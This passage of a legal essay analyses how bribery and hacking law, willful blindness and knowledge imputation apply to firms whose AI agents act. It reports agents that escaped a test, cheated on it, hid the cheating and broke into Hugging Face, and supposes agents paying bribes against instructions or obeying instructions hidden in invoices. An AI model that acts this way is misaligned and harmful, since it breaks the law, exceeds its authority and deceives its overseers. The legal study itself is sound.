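If a human sales representative bribes an official to win a contract, vicarious liability attributes both the act and the intent to the firm, even if no manager knew. But if software makes the same payment for the same reason, a court has an act to attribute and no intent. Treating the software as an employee does not fully solve this, because vicarious liability passes on a wrong that the employee committed, and no American court appears to have found that a program acted corruptly.

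When someone deliberately commits a crime through a person who doesn't know what they are doing, or who can't be held responsible for it, criminal law treats the person behind the act as having done it. This is the doctrine of innocent agency. In an English case from 1840, *R v Michael*, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum (opium in alcohol), said it was medicine, and told her to give it to the baby. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need it and left it on a mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held that the mother was guilty of murder, even though the baby wasn't poisoned in the way she had planned. American federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes" another person to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

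The doctrine deals fairly easily with a manager who tells an AI agent to pay a consultant and knows that the money is for a minister. The firm is liable through the manager, even if the agent doesn't know about the bribe or pays through a different consultant. But unlike the mother in *Michael*, who wanted the baby dead, a manager who wanted a contract and never thought about bribery has no criminal intent for the law to connect to the agent's act.

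Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the same gap in hacking law to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The hearing followed incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments, and much of it concerned OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports Ohm's argument that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in accounts of the incident would make them read like an indictment with a confession included. Yet the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a charge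 under the statute as it stands.

Elimu Kajunju, another lawyer Johnson interviewed, disagreed, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents might do this. By the third or fourth incident, Kajunju argued, companies could no longer use that excuse. This argument relies on knowledge of a risk rather than intent to commit an act, and criminal law distinguishes between the two. A haulage firm knows that some of its drivers will speed this year, but it does not intend any particular driver to do so. How far such general knowledge can support a bribery charge depends on the law of willful blindness.

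Ohm saw more promise in civil law. According to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), he pointed the senators to state negligence and product-liability claims and to the ban on unfair or deceptive trade practices. He also urged them to consider liability without fault where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wants to change the criminal law too. His bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes it. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, so prosecutors would no longer need a person who intended the break-in. But the bill concerns hacking and would leave the word "corruptly" in the FCPA unchanged.

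Britain may have a similar gap. Its hacking statute dates from 1990, and *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, questions whether recklessly releasing a system that can do such harm is an offence.

### How courts and regulators have answered

Courts and regulators have mostly refused to treat a firm's software as separate from the firm. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel, and it argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal understood this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity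 responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so he did not have to show that anyone at Air Canada meant to mislead him.

*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, is about who counts as an agent when a vendor supplies the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She saw no reason to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people, and warned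 that drawing this distinction could gut the discrimination laws. The agent in this ruling is Workday the company, not its program, and *Agents Aren't Agents* would also place responsibility on the company.

The same ruling also illustrates the intent gap. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on the tools' unequal effects, which do not require proof of intent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, and in July she extended the claim to applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

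A California statute in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. Evidence on how AI agents behave therefore remains relevant, because a deployer can argue that nobody could have expected the agent to act as it did.

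In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Under its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out.

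On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications issued a joint statement through their shared forum, the DRCF. The announcement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), describes the statement as covering how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, so it is less useful on a firm's purchasing software. In November the CMA issued its own statement on the British launch of Meta's personal agent, Muse. The CMA (2026) wrote that terms and conditions should not surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already changed its terms after talks with the regulator.

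Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), prefers to call AI agents tools. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he criticised people who describe them in human terms, which he saw as a way of shielding companies from liability. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His remarks carry some weight because he has been sceptical of regulating AI. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that Ferguson opposed the FTC's order against the maker of an AI review-writing tool, and that the agency withdrew the order under his leadership. But his example assumes that the tool did what it was told. The difficult case is an agent that was told to win a contract and paid a bribe to do it.

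All of these answers concern civil or regulatory liability. The tribunal, the judge and the CMA reach much the same result whether they compare the software to a website, a decision-maker or an employee, because the claims before them did not depend on a guilty mind. A prosecutor could cite them to argue that the agent's payment was the firm's act, but they would not help prove that the firm acted corruptly.

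### When the agent exceeds its instructions

In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English judge told a jury that a master is not liable for a servant who was "going on a frolic of his own". Under the Restatement, an employee acts outside the scope of employment when following an independent course of conduct not meant to serve any purpose of the employer. A deployer whose AI agent broke its instructions might well try this defence.

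Suppose the scanner company tells its agent to win a hospital contract, spend no more than $20,000 on marketing and make no payments to officials. The agent pays $15,000 to a consultancy that belongs to the hospital director's brother, and the company gets the contract. The agent has disobeyed an express instruction, but so had the purchasing agent in the Hilton case. The AI agent was doing the work the company gave it, entirely for the company's purposes. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) similarly observes that rogue agents in general may simply be pursuing the goal they were given by methods that exceed their authority. The frolic defence fails on these facts, and more clearly than it would for a human, who might also have been hoping for a commission.

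The defence is stronger if an outsider has taken control of the agent. A dishonest supplier could hide text in an invoice that the agent treats as an instruction, and the agent might then send money wherever the supplier wants. In 1962 a federal appeal court overturned an oil company's convictions because the employees involved had taken bribes to help another business and did not intend to benefit their employer. An agent under a supplier's control is in a similar position, at least if the deployer gained nothing from the payment. Separately, the deployer may have been negligent in letting an agent with access to its bank account read unchecked invoices.

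The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told the Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. In Liu's account of the testimony, some 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. If they were trying to pass the test, they were pursuing the goal OpenAI set, and a court could treat the break-in as part of the job. But Painter called the break-in an offshoot of a "much more ambitious goal that the agents had pursued". If agents form goals that no longer serve the firm at all, the frolic argument becomes credible. The evidence would be in the agents' logs, which a firm using this defence would have to produce.

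A deployer will also find it hard to reconcile a claim that its AI agent was on a frolic with a claim that nobody, human or machine, intended the bribe. Frolic is a defence about employees, who have purposes of their own, so a deployer that relies on it concedes that software can have a purpose too. If the agent is instead a tool, the bribe was a malfunction rather than a frolic, and the Restatement gives the user of a malfunctioning program no special protection.

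## Proving that the firm knew or chose not to know

Suppose the scanner company's AI agent pays a consultant, who passes the money to the director of a state hospital. A prosecutor can use the FCPA's ban on payments through "any person", since the consultant is a person even if the software is not. But the ban applies only if the company knew some of the money would reach an official. A manager who told the agent to win contracts may truthfully say that nobody at the company had heard of the consultant. Whether that is a defence depends on what the law accepts in place of actual knowledge.

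### From "reason to know" to "knowing"

The FCPA was originally stricter. The 1977 text banned giving money to any person "while knowing or having reason to know" that some of it would go to an official, so a firm could be guilty if it should have worked out where its commission was going but had not. Companies disliked this standard. *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Amendments of 1988* (Brennan, 1990) describes a survey by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, in which almost half of the respondents rated the phrase inadequate. No court had interpreted it. Other federal laws used similar wording mostly in civil and regulatory provisions, and critics asked whether such wording belonged in a statute that carried up to five years in prison.

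In 1988 Congress deleted "having reason to know". The House bill would have made it a crime to consciously disregard a high probability of a bribe, and would have imposed civil liability for recklessly disregarding a "substantial risk" of one, with a defence for firms that had exercised due diligence. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills dropped the civil standard and the defence, and kept the single word "knowing", which it defined.

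The definition, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, covers people who are aware of a fact or firmly believe it, and people who are aware that a result is substantially certain. It then adds anyone who "is aware of a high probability of the existence of such circumstance". There is one exception, for a person who "actually believes that such circumstance does not exist". This belief must be sincere, but the text does not require it to be reasonable. A manager who honestly trusted a developer's promise that its agent could never pay a bribe would therefore have a defence, even if the promise was a silly one to trust. (Jurors might doubt that anyone had believed it.)

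As Brennan recounts, the committee's report explained that under the new word, "willful blindness" and "deliberate ignorance" would be enough for a conviction, but "simple negligence" and "mere foolishness" would not. The committee had in mind managers who choose not to ask because they expect to dislike the answer. Brennan feared that the change might prevent serious prosecutions altogether, but it did not.

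### The case against Frederic Bourke

Courts have rarely had to apply this definition in a contested trial, and the best-known example is *United States v. Kozeny*. In the late 1990s Azerbaijan was selling state companies in exchange for vouchers, and the financier Viktor Kozeny wanted to buy the state oil company, SOCAR. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *USA v. Bourke* (2011), officials demanded an "entry fee" of $8 million to $12 million and two-thirds of the vouchers, which would have given them two-thirds of the profits without investing anything. Kozeny agreed, and in 1998 nearly $7 million in intended bribes went to a Swiss account for officials and their relatives. Frederic Bourke, co-founder of an accessories company, set up an investment vehicle that put about $8 million into Kozeny's venture. The privatisation never happened, and Kozeny told investors that their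 vouchers were worthless.

Kozeny stayed in the Bahamas and never faced trial. Bourke went on trial in June 2009. Just before it began, prosecutors dropped the charge that he had violated the FCPA himself (Southern District of New York, 2009). He still faced charges of conspiring to violate the FCPA, conspiring to launder money, and lying to the FBI. The jury acquitted him of the money-laundering charge and convicted him of the other two.

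The prosecution's main case was that Bourke actually knew about the bribes. Kozeny's lawyer testified to explaining the scheme to Bourke on a walk in Baku, and jurors heard that Bourke had repeatedly asked whether Kozeny was "giving enough". The jury could also convict him on the basis of conscious avoidance, the Second Circuit's name for willful blindness. The judge told jurors that awareness of a high probability of bribery amounted to knowledge if Bourke "consciously and intentionally avoided confirming that fact", and only if he did so "because he wanted to be able to deny knowledge". They could not convict him if he had missed the bribes through negligence or actually believed the deal was legal.

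On appeal, Bourke argued that no evidence justified this instruction. The Second Circuit disagreed and upheld the conviction. Bourke knew that corruption was pervasive in Azerbaijan and that the press called Kozeny the "Pirate of Prague". He had joined the boards of two American advisory companies instead of the board of Kozeny's main company. This let him take part without learning what the main company did. The judges gave most weight to a recorded call with another investor and their lawyers, in which Bourke wondered what they would do if somebody told them about a $10 million bribe. Bourke's own lawyer testified to having warned him that he could not just look the other way.

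The recording is weaker evidence than the judges suggest. They date it to 18 May 1999, months after Kozeny had given up on SOCAR, although their account of the facts seems to place the conversation before July 1998, when Bourke joined the advisory boards. Bourke's worries in 1999 are only indirect evidence of what he suspected when he invested.

For AI agents, the most useful part of the ruling may be its treatment of evidence about other investors. A lawyer for Texas Pacific Group, an investment firm that had considered the deal, testified about meeting Kozeny's lawyer, reading the press coverage and advising against investing. Bourke had access to the same sources, so jurors could ask why he had not sent his own lawyers to find out the same. But the judge did not let him call an official from Columbia University, which had invested through a hedge fund, to show how much checking others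 had done. That official had never met Kozeny or been to Azerbaijan. If other firms had tested the same AI agent and caught it paying bribes, a prosecutor could similarly use their results against a deployer that had access to the same test. To show that nobody runs such tests, a deployer would need examples from firms in its own position.

Bourke's general knowledge that Azerbaijan was corrupt in 1998 helped to show what he suspected, but the court also relied on what he knew about Kozeny and on what he did to keep his distance. Knowing in 2026 that AI agents sometimes cheat is rather like that kind of general knowledge.

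Conscious avoidance can substitute for knowledge but not for intent. The jury still had to find that Bourke intended the conspiracy to achieve its object, which was to bribe officials corruptly. A jury would also have to find that a manager who suspected what an AI agent was doing had such an intent, though a manager who lets a payment through while thinking it is very probably a bribe will struggle to describe an innocent purpose.

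### What counts as avoidance

The Supreme Court set out a test of willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers decided six months before the Second Circuit ruled on Bourke's appeal. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringement* summarises the facts. The American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked an American patent lawyer for an opinion that it was free to sell the result, without telling the lawyer that it had copied SEB's product.

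Pentalpha said it had not known of SEB's patent, but the Supreme Court held that willful blindness was enough. The defendant must subjectively believe that a fact is highly probable and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The Court added the second requirement to limit the doctrine to conduct more culpable than recklessness or negligence.

The FCPA's definition of knowledge does not require deliberate avoidance. Its wording closely follows the Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal code, and *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022) points out that the Code does not require it either. A prosecutor could therefore argue that awareness of a high probability is enough by itself. The judge in Bourke's trial required more than the statute does, and *Global-Tech* may require still more.

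Suppose the scanner company's AI agent reports that it will pay $40,000 to a consultancy with no staff, which the hospital director recommended. The payment will go through unless the company's sales director stops it, and she does not. Whether the tests are met then depends on what she thought and why she did nothing.

| What the sales director thinks and does | FCPA definition | Instruction at Bourke's trial | *Global-Tech* |
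|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it is very probably a bribe, and is too busy to care | Knows | Does not know | Does not know |
| Thinks it is very probably a bribe, and asks nothing so that she can deny knowing | Knows | Knows | Disputable, since she took no active step |
| Thinks it is very probably a bribe, and has payees' names removed from her reports so that she can deny knowing | Knows | Knows | Knows |
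| Finds it suspicious, but sincerely believes the developer's assurance that the agent cannot pay bribes | Does not know | Does not know | Does not know |
| Thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is a bribe | Does not know (reckless) | Does not know | Does not know |
| Never opens the report, though a careful director would have | Does not know (negligent) | Does not know | Does not know |

The second row matters most for AI agents, because a deployer can stay ignorant just by not opening the logs. The Second Circuit's cases are fairly favorable to prosecutors here, since they allow jurors to infer avoidance when the circumstances were so overwhelmingly suspicious that failing to ask must have been deliberate. A defendant relying on *Global-Tech* would reply that failing to ask does not count as an action.

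Lawyers have not settled which test governs the FCPA. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggested that *Global-Tech* might extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge, yet the Second Circuit discussed conscious avoidance at length in Bourke's appeal without citing *Global-Tech*. Soon afterwards, Morrison & Foerster's *Is "Conscious Avoidance" Sufficient To Establish Knowledge Under The FCPA* (2012) concluded that the answer depended on the court.

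The last two rows of the table would have had different results under other wording. The 1977 wording would arguably have covered the director who never opened the report, and the House's civil standard might have covered the one who saw a 20 percent chance.

Simons compares two couriers to explain why the law stops short of them. One is almost certain that a package contains drugs, and the other thinks there is a 20 percent chance. Other things being equal, the first is more to blame for going ahead despite a much greater risk of committing a crime. Willful blindness is recklessness plus a bad reason for not finding out, and the bad reason is supposed to make the person as culpable as someone who knew. Without one, the doctrine should not apply. Simons mentions a driver who claimed she first suspected there were drugs in her car on a highway, where it was unsafe to stop and look.

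### Conduct that could count as avoidance

A deployer can avoid learning what its AI agent does in several ways, and each of them has an innocent explanation.

Giving the agent only a profit goal is the weakest evidence that the firm chose not to know. It makes cheating more likely, as Köbis and colleagues found with their goal dial, but the firm is just as able to discover the cheating afterwards. The manager can also argue that nobody gives a human sales representative a list of crimes to avoid. It would look worse if the manager had deleted a ban on payments to officials from an earlier draft of the instructions.

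Switching off the agent's records is much stronger evidence, because it is an action and it removes the means of finding out. But a firm may have innocent reasons to do so, since logs cost money to store and may contain personal data that privacy law discourages firms from keeping. The timing will often help distinguish these reasons from avoidance. Deleting logs after 30 days is an ordinary retention policy if the firm chose it before the agent made its first sale, but the firm would need to explain why it chose this the day after an engineer asked about an unfamiliar consultancy. The Second Circuit remarked that direct evidence of avoidance is rare, since nobody announces, "Stop! I think you are about to discuss a crime". It may be less rare with software, because many business systems record who changed a setting and when.

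A firm that ignores alerts will usually blame false alarms. This is a good excuse if the monitoring system flags hundreds of payments a week and nearly all turn out to be fine, because people stop reading warnings that are nearly always wrong. The excuse is weak if a manager silenced alerts about one consultancy but kept reading the rest.

Declining to run a known test is harder to judge. Tests cost money, and a manager could sincerely think that a published one would reveal nothing useful about the firm's own agent. Delaying deployment to run a test may also do harm. Simons borrows an example from Alexander Sarch, a philosopher of criminal law, in which a drug manufacturer decides not to study a risk to a few patients because the delay would deny many others an immediate benefit. Even if that decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, so the manufacturer is less culpable than one that knew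 patients would be harmed. A deployer that skipped a two-hour test to save a small fee would have little justification of this kind. But if it had no particular suspicion to confirm, it was careless at most.

Pentalpha's method would work with AI agents too. A deployer could ask an outside specialist to certify its agent, but supply a version without the sales target or the agent's history of dealing with a particular distributor. The certificate would be accurate only about the version the specialist saw. Bourke sat on a different board, and the equivalent here might be to have a vendor run the agent and keep all the logs. Plenty of firms outsource software for ordinary reasons, so a prosecutor would need evidence of why this one did, such as an email in which a manager asks the vendor not to send details of commissions.

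### Knowing the rate but not the transaction

An AI agent, unlike a human sales representative, might have a measured rate of misconduct. Suppose the scanner company tests its agent, finds that it breaks the law or the company's rules in 1 transaction in 1,000, and then lets it carry out 10,000 transactions. The company should expect around 10 violations. If each transaction carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 percent, even though the chance for any given transaction is only 0.1 percent.

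Two features of this calculation help the company. First, the rate covers every kind of violation, and most will not be bribes. If only 1 violation in 100 is a bribe, the chance of at least one bribe in 10,000 transactions falls to about 9.5 percent, which is hardly a high probability. Second, the calculation assumes that violations are spread evenly. If they cluster in certain agents, as they may have in Li and colleagues' vending-machine study, the chance of at least one is also lower.

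Suppose, though, that all 10 expected violations are bribes paid through consultants, and that the company knows this. It then knows with near certainty that some of its money will reach officials, but it has no idea which payments will.

The prosecutor's best argument is in the wording of the statute. The FCPA bans authorising a payment as well as making one, and it is enough to know that "all or a portion of such money" will go to an official. If the company authorised all 10,000 payments at once, when it switched the agent on, then "such money" is arguably the whole budget, and the company is aware that a portion of it is substantially certain to end up as bribes. A manager who personally signed 10,000 cheques, knowing that 10 were bribes, would have a weak defence in not knowing which ones, and it is hard to see why a firm should be treated more leniently because it automated its payments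 so thoroughly that nobody looks at them.

The defence can use the wording as well. Knowledge based on high probability must concern "a particular circumstance", which for each consultant is whether that consultant will pay an official. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the company can sincerely believe that the consultant will not, and be right 999 times in 1,000. It could say the same of every consultant, and each belief would be reasonable even though the company knows that they cannot all be true.

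A rule based on the total would also make guilt depend on size. Ten companies that each ran the same agent for 1,000 transactions would each have a 63 percent chance of at least one bribe. Together they would pay as many bribes as the one large company and be just as careful, but only the large company would "know" that its agent would pay a bribe. However low the rate, a firm with enough transactions, such as a bank that processes a billion payments a year, can be nearly certain that some of them are corrupt.

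Simons defended this side of the question in an earlier article, *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A company that builds office towers can be practically certain that some workers will be injured over the years, but people do not judge it as they would someone who knowingly injured a worker. They judge it by whether the risk was worth taking and what the company did to reduce it. Building more towers makes the company more certain that injuries will occur, but it does not make building any one tower more wrongful. The comparison helps the deployer less than it may seem to, because injuries are an unwanted side effect of building something useful, whereas a bribe that wins a contract brings the deployer money. If the deployer had compared two agents and chosen the one with the higher bribery rate because it won more contracts, that choice would be stronger evidence against it than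 the calculation itself.

Sarch puts more weight on what a person could have found out. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* bases the doctrine on a duty of reasonable investigation. Someone who suspects a fact and acts without making the inquiries this duty requires can be as culpable as someone who knew. But as Webster (2021) summarizes Sarch's thesis, the ignorance itself must be culpable enough to make up for the missing knowledge.

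On this view the rate matters less than how easily the company could have found the 10 bribes. Suppose a monitoring program would flag 9 bribes in 10 and 1 percent of honest payments. It would flag about 109 of 10,000 payments, including 9 bribes. Someone could review 109 payments in a few days. A company that knew the rate and could get the program cheaply, but decided not to, would struggle to explain this as an ordinary business decision. But Sarch also distinguishes ignorance of one suspected fact from blanket ignorance of a range of foreseen risks, and he treats the second as a possible substitute for recklessness. A company that monitors nothing fits the second description better. The FCPA does not punish recklessness about bribes, because Congress dropped that standard in 1988.

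The same figures show how knowledge of a rate can turn into knowledge of a transaction. One alert raises the chance that a payment is a bribe from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent, which is still not a high probability. If a second, independent program of the same quality flags the payment as well, the chance rises to about 89 percent. A manager who understands this and lets the payment through is aware of a high probability about a particular payment, and the statistical problem has gone. (Real monitoring programs are seldom independent, since they tend to make the same mistakes, so a second alert usually adds less.)

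The defence therefore has the stronger argument about a payment unless the company had reason to suspect that particular payee, in which case the prosecution does. A measured rate makes ignoring such grounds for suspicion harder to excuse.

### Whose mind counts

In Bourke's case, the jury had to decide one man's state of mind. A deployer's decisions about an AI agent may be spread across several teams. Suppose that in March an engineer sees the agent paying unexplained "facilitators" in a test. In April a privacy officer who doesn't know about the test shortens how long the company keeps logs. In May a sales manager who knows about neither gives the agent its target. The company now has a suspicion and has taken a step that kept it from learning more, but none of the three employees was willfully blind, because the person who took the step did not have the suspicion.

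Courts have sometimes added up what different employees knew and treated the total as the company's knowledge. Even if a court did that here, it would not be enough, because willful blindness also requires a culpable reason for staying ignorant. The privacy officer had a good reason, and a cost or privacy decision does not become a decision to avoid the truth because an engineer elsewhere in the company had seen something worrying.

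The result changes if somebody arranged the split. An executive who hears about the March test and orders that no results go to the sales department has both the suspicion and the motive, and vicarious liability can attribute both to the company. So a prosecutor would want to know who decides which reports go to whom. The Justice Department's 2025 guidelines focus on individuals, which gives prosecutors another reason to ask. Under those guidelines, a company whose teams simply failed to talk to each other would probably escape an FCPA bribery charge.

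Sarch's *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) defends versions of his rules for corporations, and would treat some ignorance that a person recklessly or negligently preserved as a more serious mental state. Ferzan's review of the book, *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, singles out its discussion of corporations for praise. These are proposals for changing the law, though, and a court applying the FCPA in 2026 would have to start from the statute's definition of knowing, which is written about "a person" who is aware or believes.

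If a developer's tests found that its agent pays bribes under pressure, the deployer does not know this merely because it bought the agent. If the developer sent the deployer the results, someone there probably had the chance to read them. Failing to read them shows negligence, but an email saying "let's not open that" would suggest that the deployer chose not to know.

### The danger of punishing carelessness

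Defendants have long complained that willful blindness lets juries convict people who were merely careless. Bourke argued this on appeal. The Second Circuit answered that the judge had told jurors not to convict for negligence and that there was no reason to think they had ignored this. But the same court had recognised in an earlier case that if a judge gives a willful blindness instruction without evidence of deliberate avoidance, jurors might decide that the defendant did not know and still convict because the defendant "had not tried hard enough to learn the truth".

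Simons takes the complaint seriously and recommends that courts either narrow the doctrine considerably or, preferably, stop using it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately and fairly. He accepts the doctrine in principle, but worries that courts define it in different ways and that nobody knows much about how ordinary people understand terms such as "recklessness" and "deliberate avoidance". He also leaves open whether courts were right to read willful blindness into statutes that say only "knowing". That doubt is weaker for the FCPA, because Congress wrote the high-probability rule into the Act.

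Sarch (2017) worries about the opposite mistake. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* argues that the existing doctrine covers people who make a conscious effort to stay ignorant, but not lawyers, accountants and other professionals who recklessly let their ignorance of a client's fraud continue. A deployer that never reads its agent's logs is in a similar position. It gains from the agent's sales and would lose by reading them, and it can stay ignorant without making any effort.

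Both worries seem justified for AI agents. Sarch's is about a firm's incentives beforehand, which a jury instruction does little to change if the firm expects to escape liability anyway. Simons's is about the trial, and AI agents probably make that problem worse. After a bribe comes to light, an investigator can search millions of log entries and find the one alert that named the right consultant. In court, that alert will look impossible to miss, but the manager may have received it along with a hundred others, nearly all of them false. Jurors need to see those other alerts too in order to judge what the manager believed.

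## Treating what the agent recorded as the firm's knowledge

Suppose no alert reached the manager. The scanner company's AI agent looked up a consultancy, found that it belonged to the hospital director's brother, recorded this in its working notes and paid the consultancy $15,000. The fact is on the company's servers, but no employee has read it. If a human sales representative had learned the same thing and told nobody, American law would usually treat the company as knowing it, which lawyers call imputation. If imputation extended to software, a prosecutor would have much less need to prove willful blindness.

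### How imputation works

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency sets out the general rule in section 5.03. The law imputes to the principal a fact that an agent "knows or has reason to know" if knowledge of it is "material to the agent's duties to the principal".

A court therefore starts with what the agent knew or could have inferred. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of an estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a building, recognises a sign of termites and checks no further. Her client, the seller, then has reason to know about the termites too. If she had never visited the building, there would be nothing to impute, although the seller might still be liable for failing to inspect it. (DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Restatement's Reporter, who leads the drafting.)

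The fact must also matter to the agent's job. A consultancy's ownership matters to a representative who hires consultants, but not to a driver who delivers scanners and hears the same gossip. The representative's knowledge binds the principal even if, as the court put it in *Chaikovska v. Ernst & Young, LLP*, the information is "never actually communicated". American courts also mostly ignore where the agent learned the fact. In 1884, however, an English court declined to impute to a company what its secretary had learned at a family gathering on the day of a relative's funeral.

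The law does not impute to the principal facts that the agent must keep confidential for somebody else, or facts that the agent has forgotten by the time of the transaction. Section 5.04 also makes an exception for an agent who acts against the principal. The principal's knowledge is not automatically imputed to the agent, but a principal cannot escape liability by keeping the agent ignorant. In DeMott's example, an art collector who lets an unsuspecting agent sell a forgery as a Vermeer is as liable as if she had shown the buyer a false catalogue.

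### Why silence does not protect the firm

Courts have traditionally justified imputing an agent's knowledge to the principal by saying that the two are legally one person, or that an agent has a duty to pass on important facts and has presumably done so. DeMott finds both explanations incomplete. Courts impute knowledge even when the principal can prove that the agent said nothing, or when the agent kept quiet on the principal's own instructions.

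DeMott explains imputation by pointing out that agents notice what their principals would rather not hear. A representative paid only for closed deals has a reason to keep quiet about the director's brother, and the company created that reason when it set the commission. Without imputation, the company could keep the contract if nobody discovered the bribe and disown the representative if somebody did, an arrangement DeMott calls "heads I win, tails you lose". The rule can be unfair to a company that chose and supervised its agents carefully. DeMott accepts this partly because a rule based on fault would be harder to apply.

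The deployer of an AI agent has the same opportunity, because it sets the goal and decides what the agent reports. It can ask for monthly totals and leave the payees' names in the logs. The agent has no commission to protect, but it may still leave out bad news. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists sycophancy (giving the answer the user would prefer) and deception among the behaviours that make an AI agent hard to supervise.

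Imputation mainly governs civil disputes between a principal and outsiders. In American criminal cases, vicarious liability has much the same effect, because it attributes an employee's knowledge to the company. Section 5.03 is also broader than the FCPA, because Congress removed "reason to know" from the bribery ban in 1988. Evidence like the estate agent's sawdust would be enough for a civil claim, but would support a bribery charge only if it made the agent aware of a high probability that the fact in question existed.

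### Adding up what employees know

In a large company, the incriminating facts may be spread among people who each know something harmless. The best-known precedent for combining what they know is the First Circuit's *United States of America v. Bank of New England, N.A* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. According to LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a customer named James McDonough visited one branch 31 times between May 1983 and July 1984 to withdraw large sums, using several cheques at a time, each for less than $10,000. Some employees knew only about the withdrawals, and others only about the reporting duty. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". The jury convicted the bank, and the appeal court upheld the conviction.

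The offence also had to be willful, and the prosecution could not prove that just by adding together what individual employees knew. The appeal court accepted that the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties could show willfulness. The case is therefore weaker authority than it first appears for combining employees' innocent knowledge into a guilty state of mind.

In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to treat the combined knowledge of a company's employees as the company's own. The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reusing radioactive materials, and the government alleged that it had concealed business ties that created a conflict of interest. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly bill the government on false terms. Gibson Dunn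 (2011) reported that the appeal court threw out a $6.49 million verdict and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had given the jury a collective-knowledge instruction. Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes the court's objection that such an instruction lets the government prove guilt by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge".

The False Claims Act also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so the government had another way to hold a company liable if it kept its departments apart. The FCPA has no recklessness standard for bribery. The defence could argue that a court unwilling to add up what different departments knew under the broader statute has even less reason to do so under the narrower one. That is a better argument than the one a prosecutor could make, that the lack of a recklessness standard makes adding up their knowledge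 more necessary.

An AI agent may itself combine information held by different departments. At the scanner company, the sales team has an email in which the hospital director recommends the consultancy, the legal team has a company register that names the director's brother as its owner, and the finance team has the invoice. If the agent retrieved all three before it paid, the prosecutor doesn't need a doctrine of collective knowledge, only a rule that the agent's record counts as the company's knowledge. A company could bring back the problem of scattered knowledge by giving each department its own agent with a separate memory, and it might have good privacy and security reasons for doing so.

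### English law and senior managers

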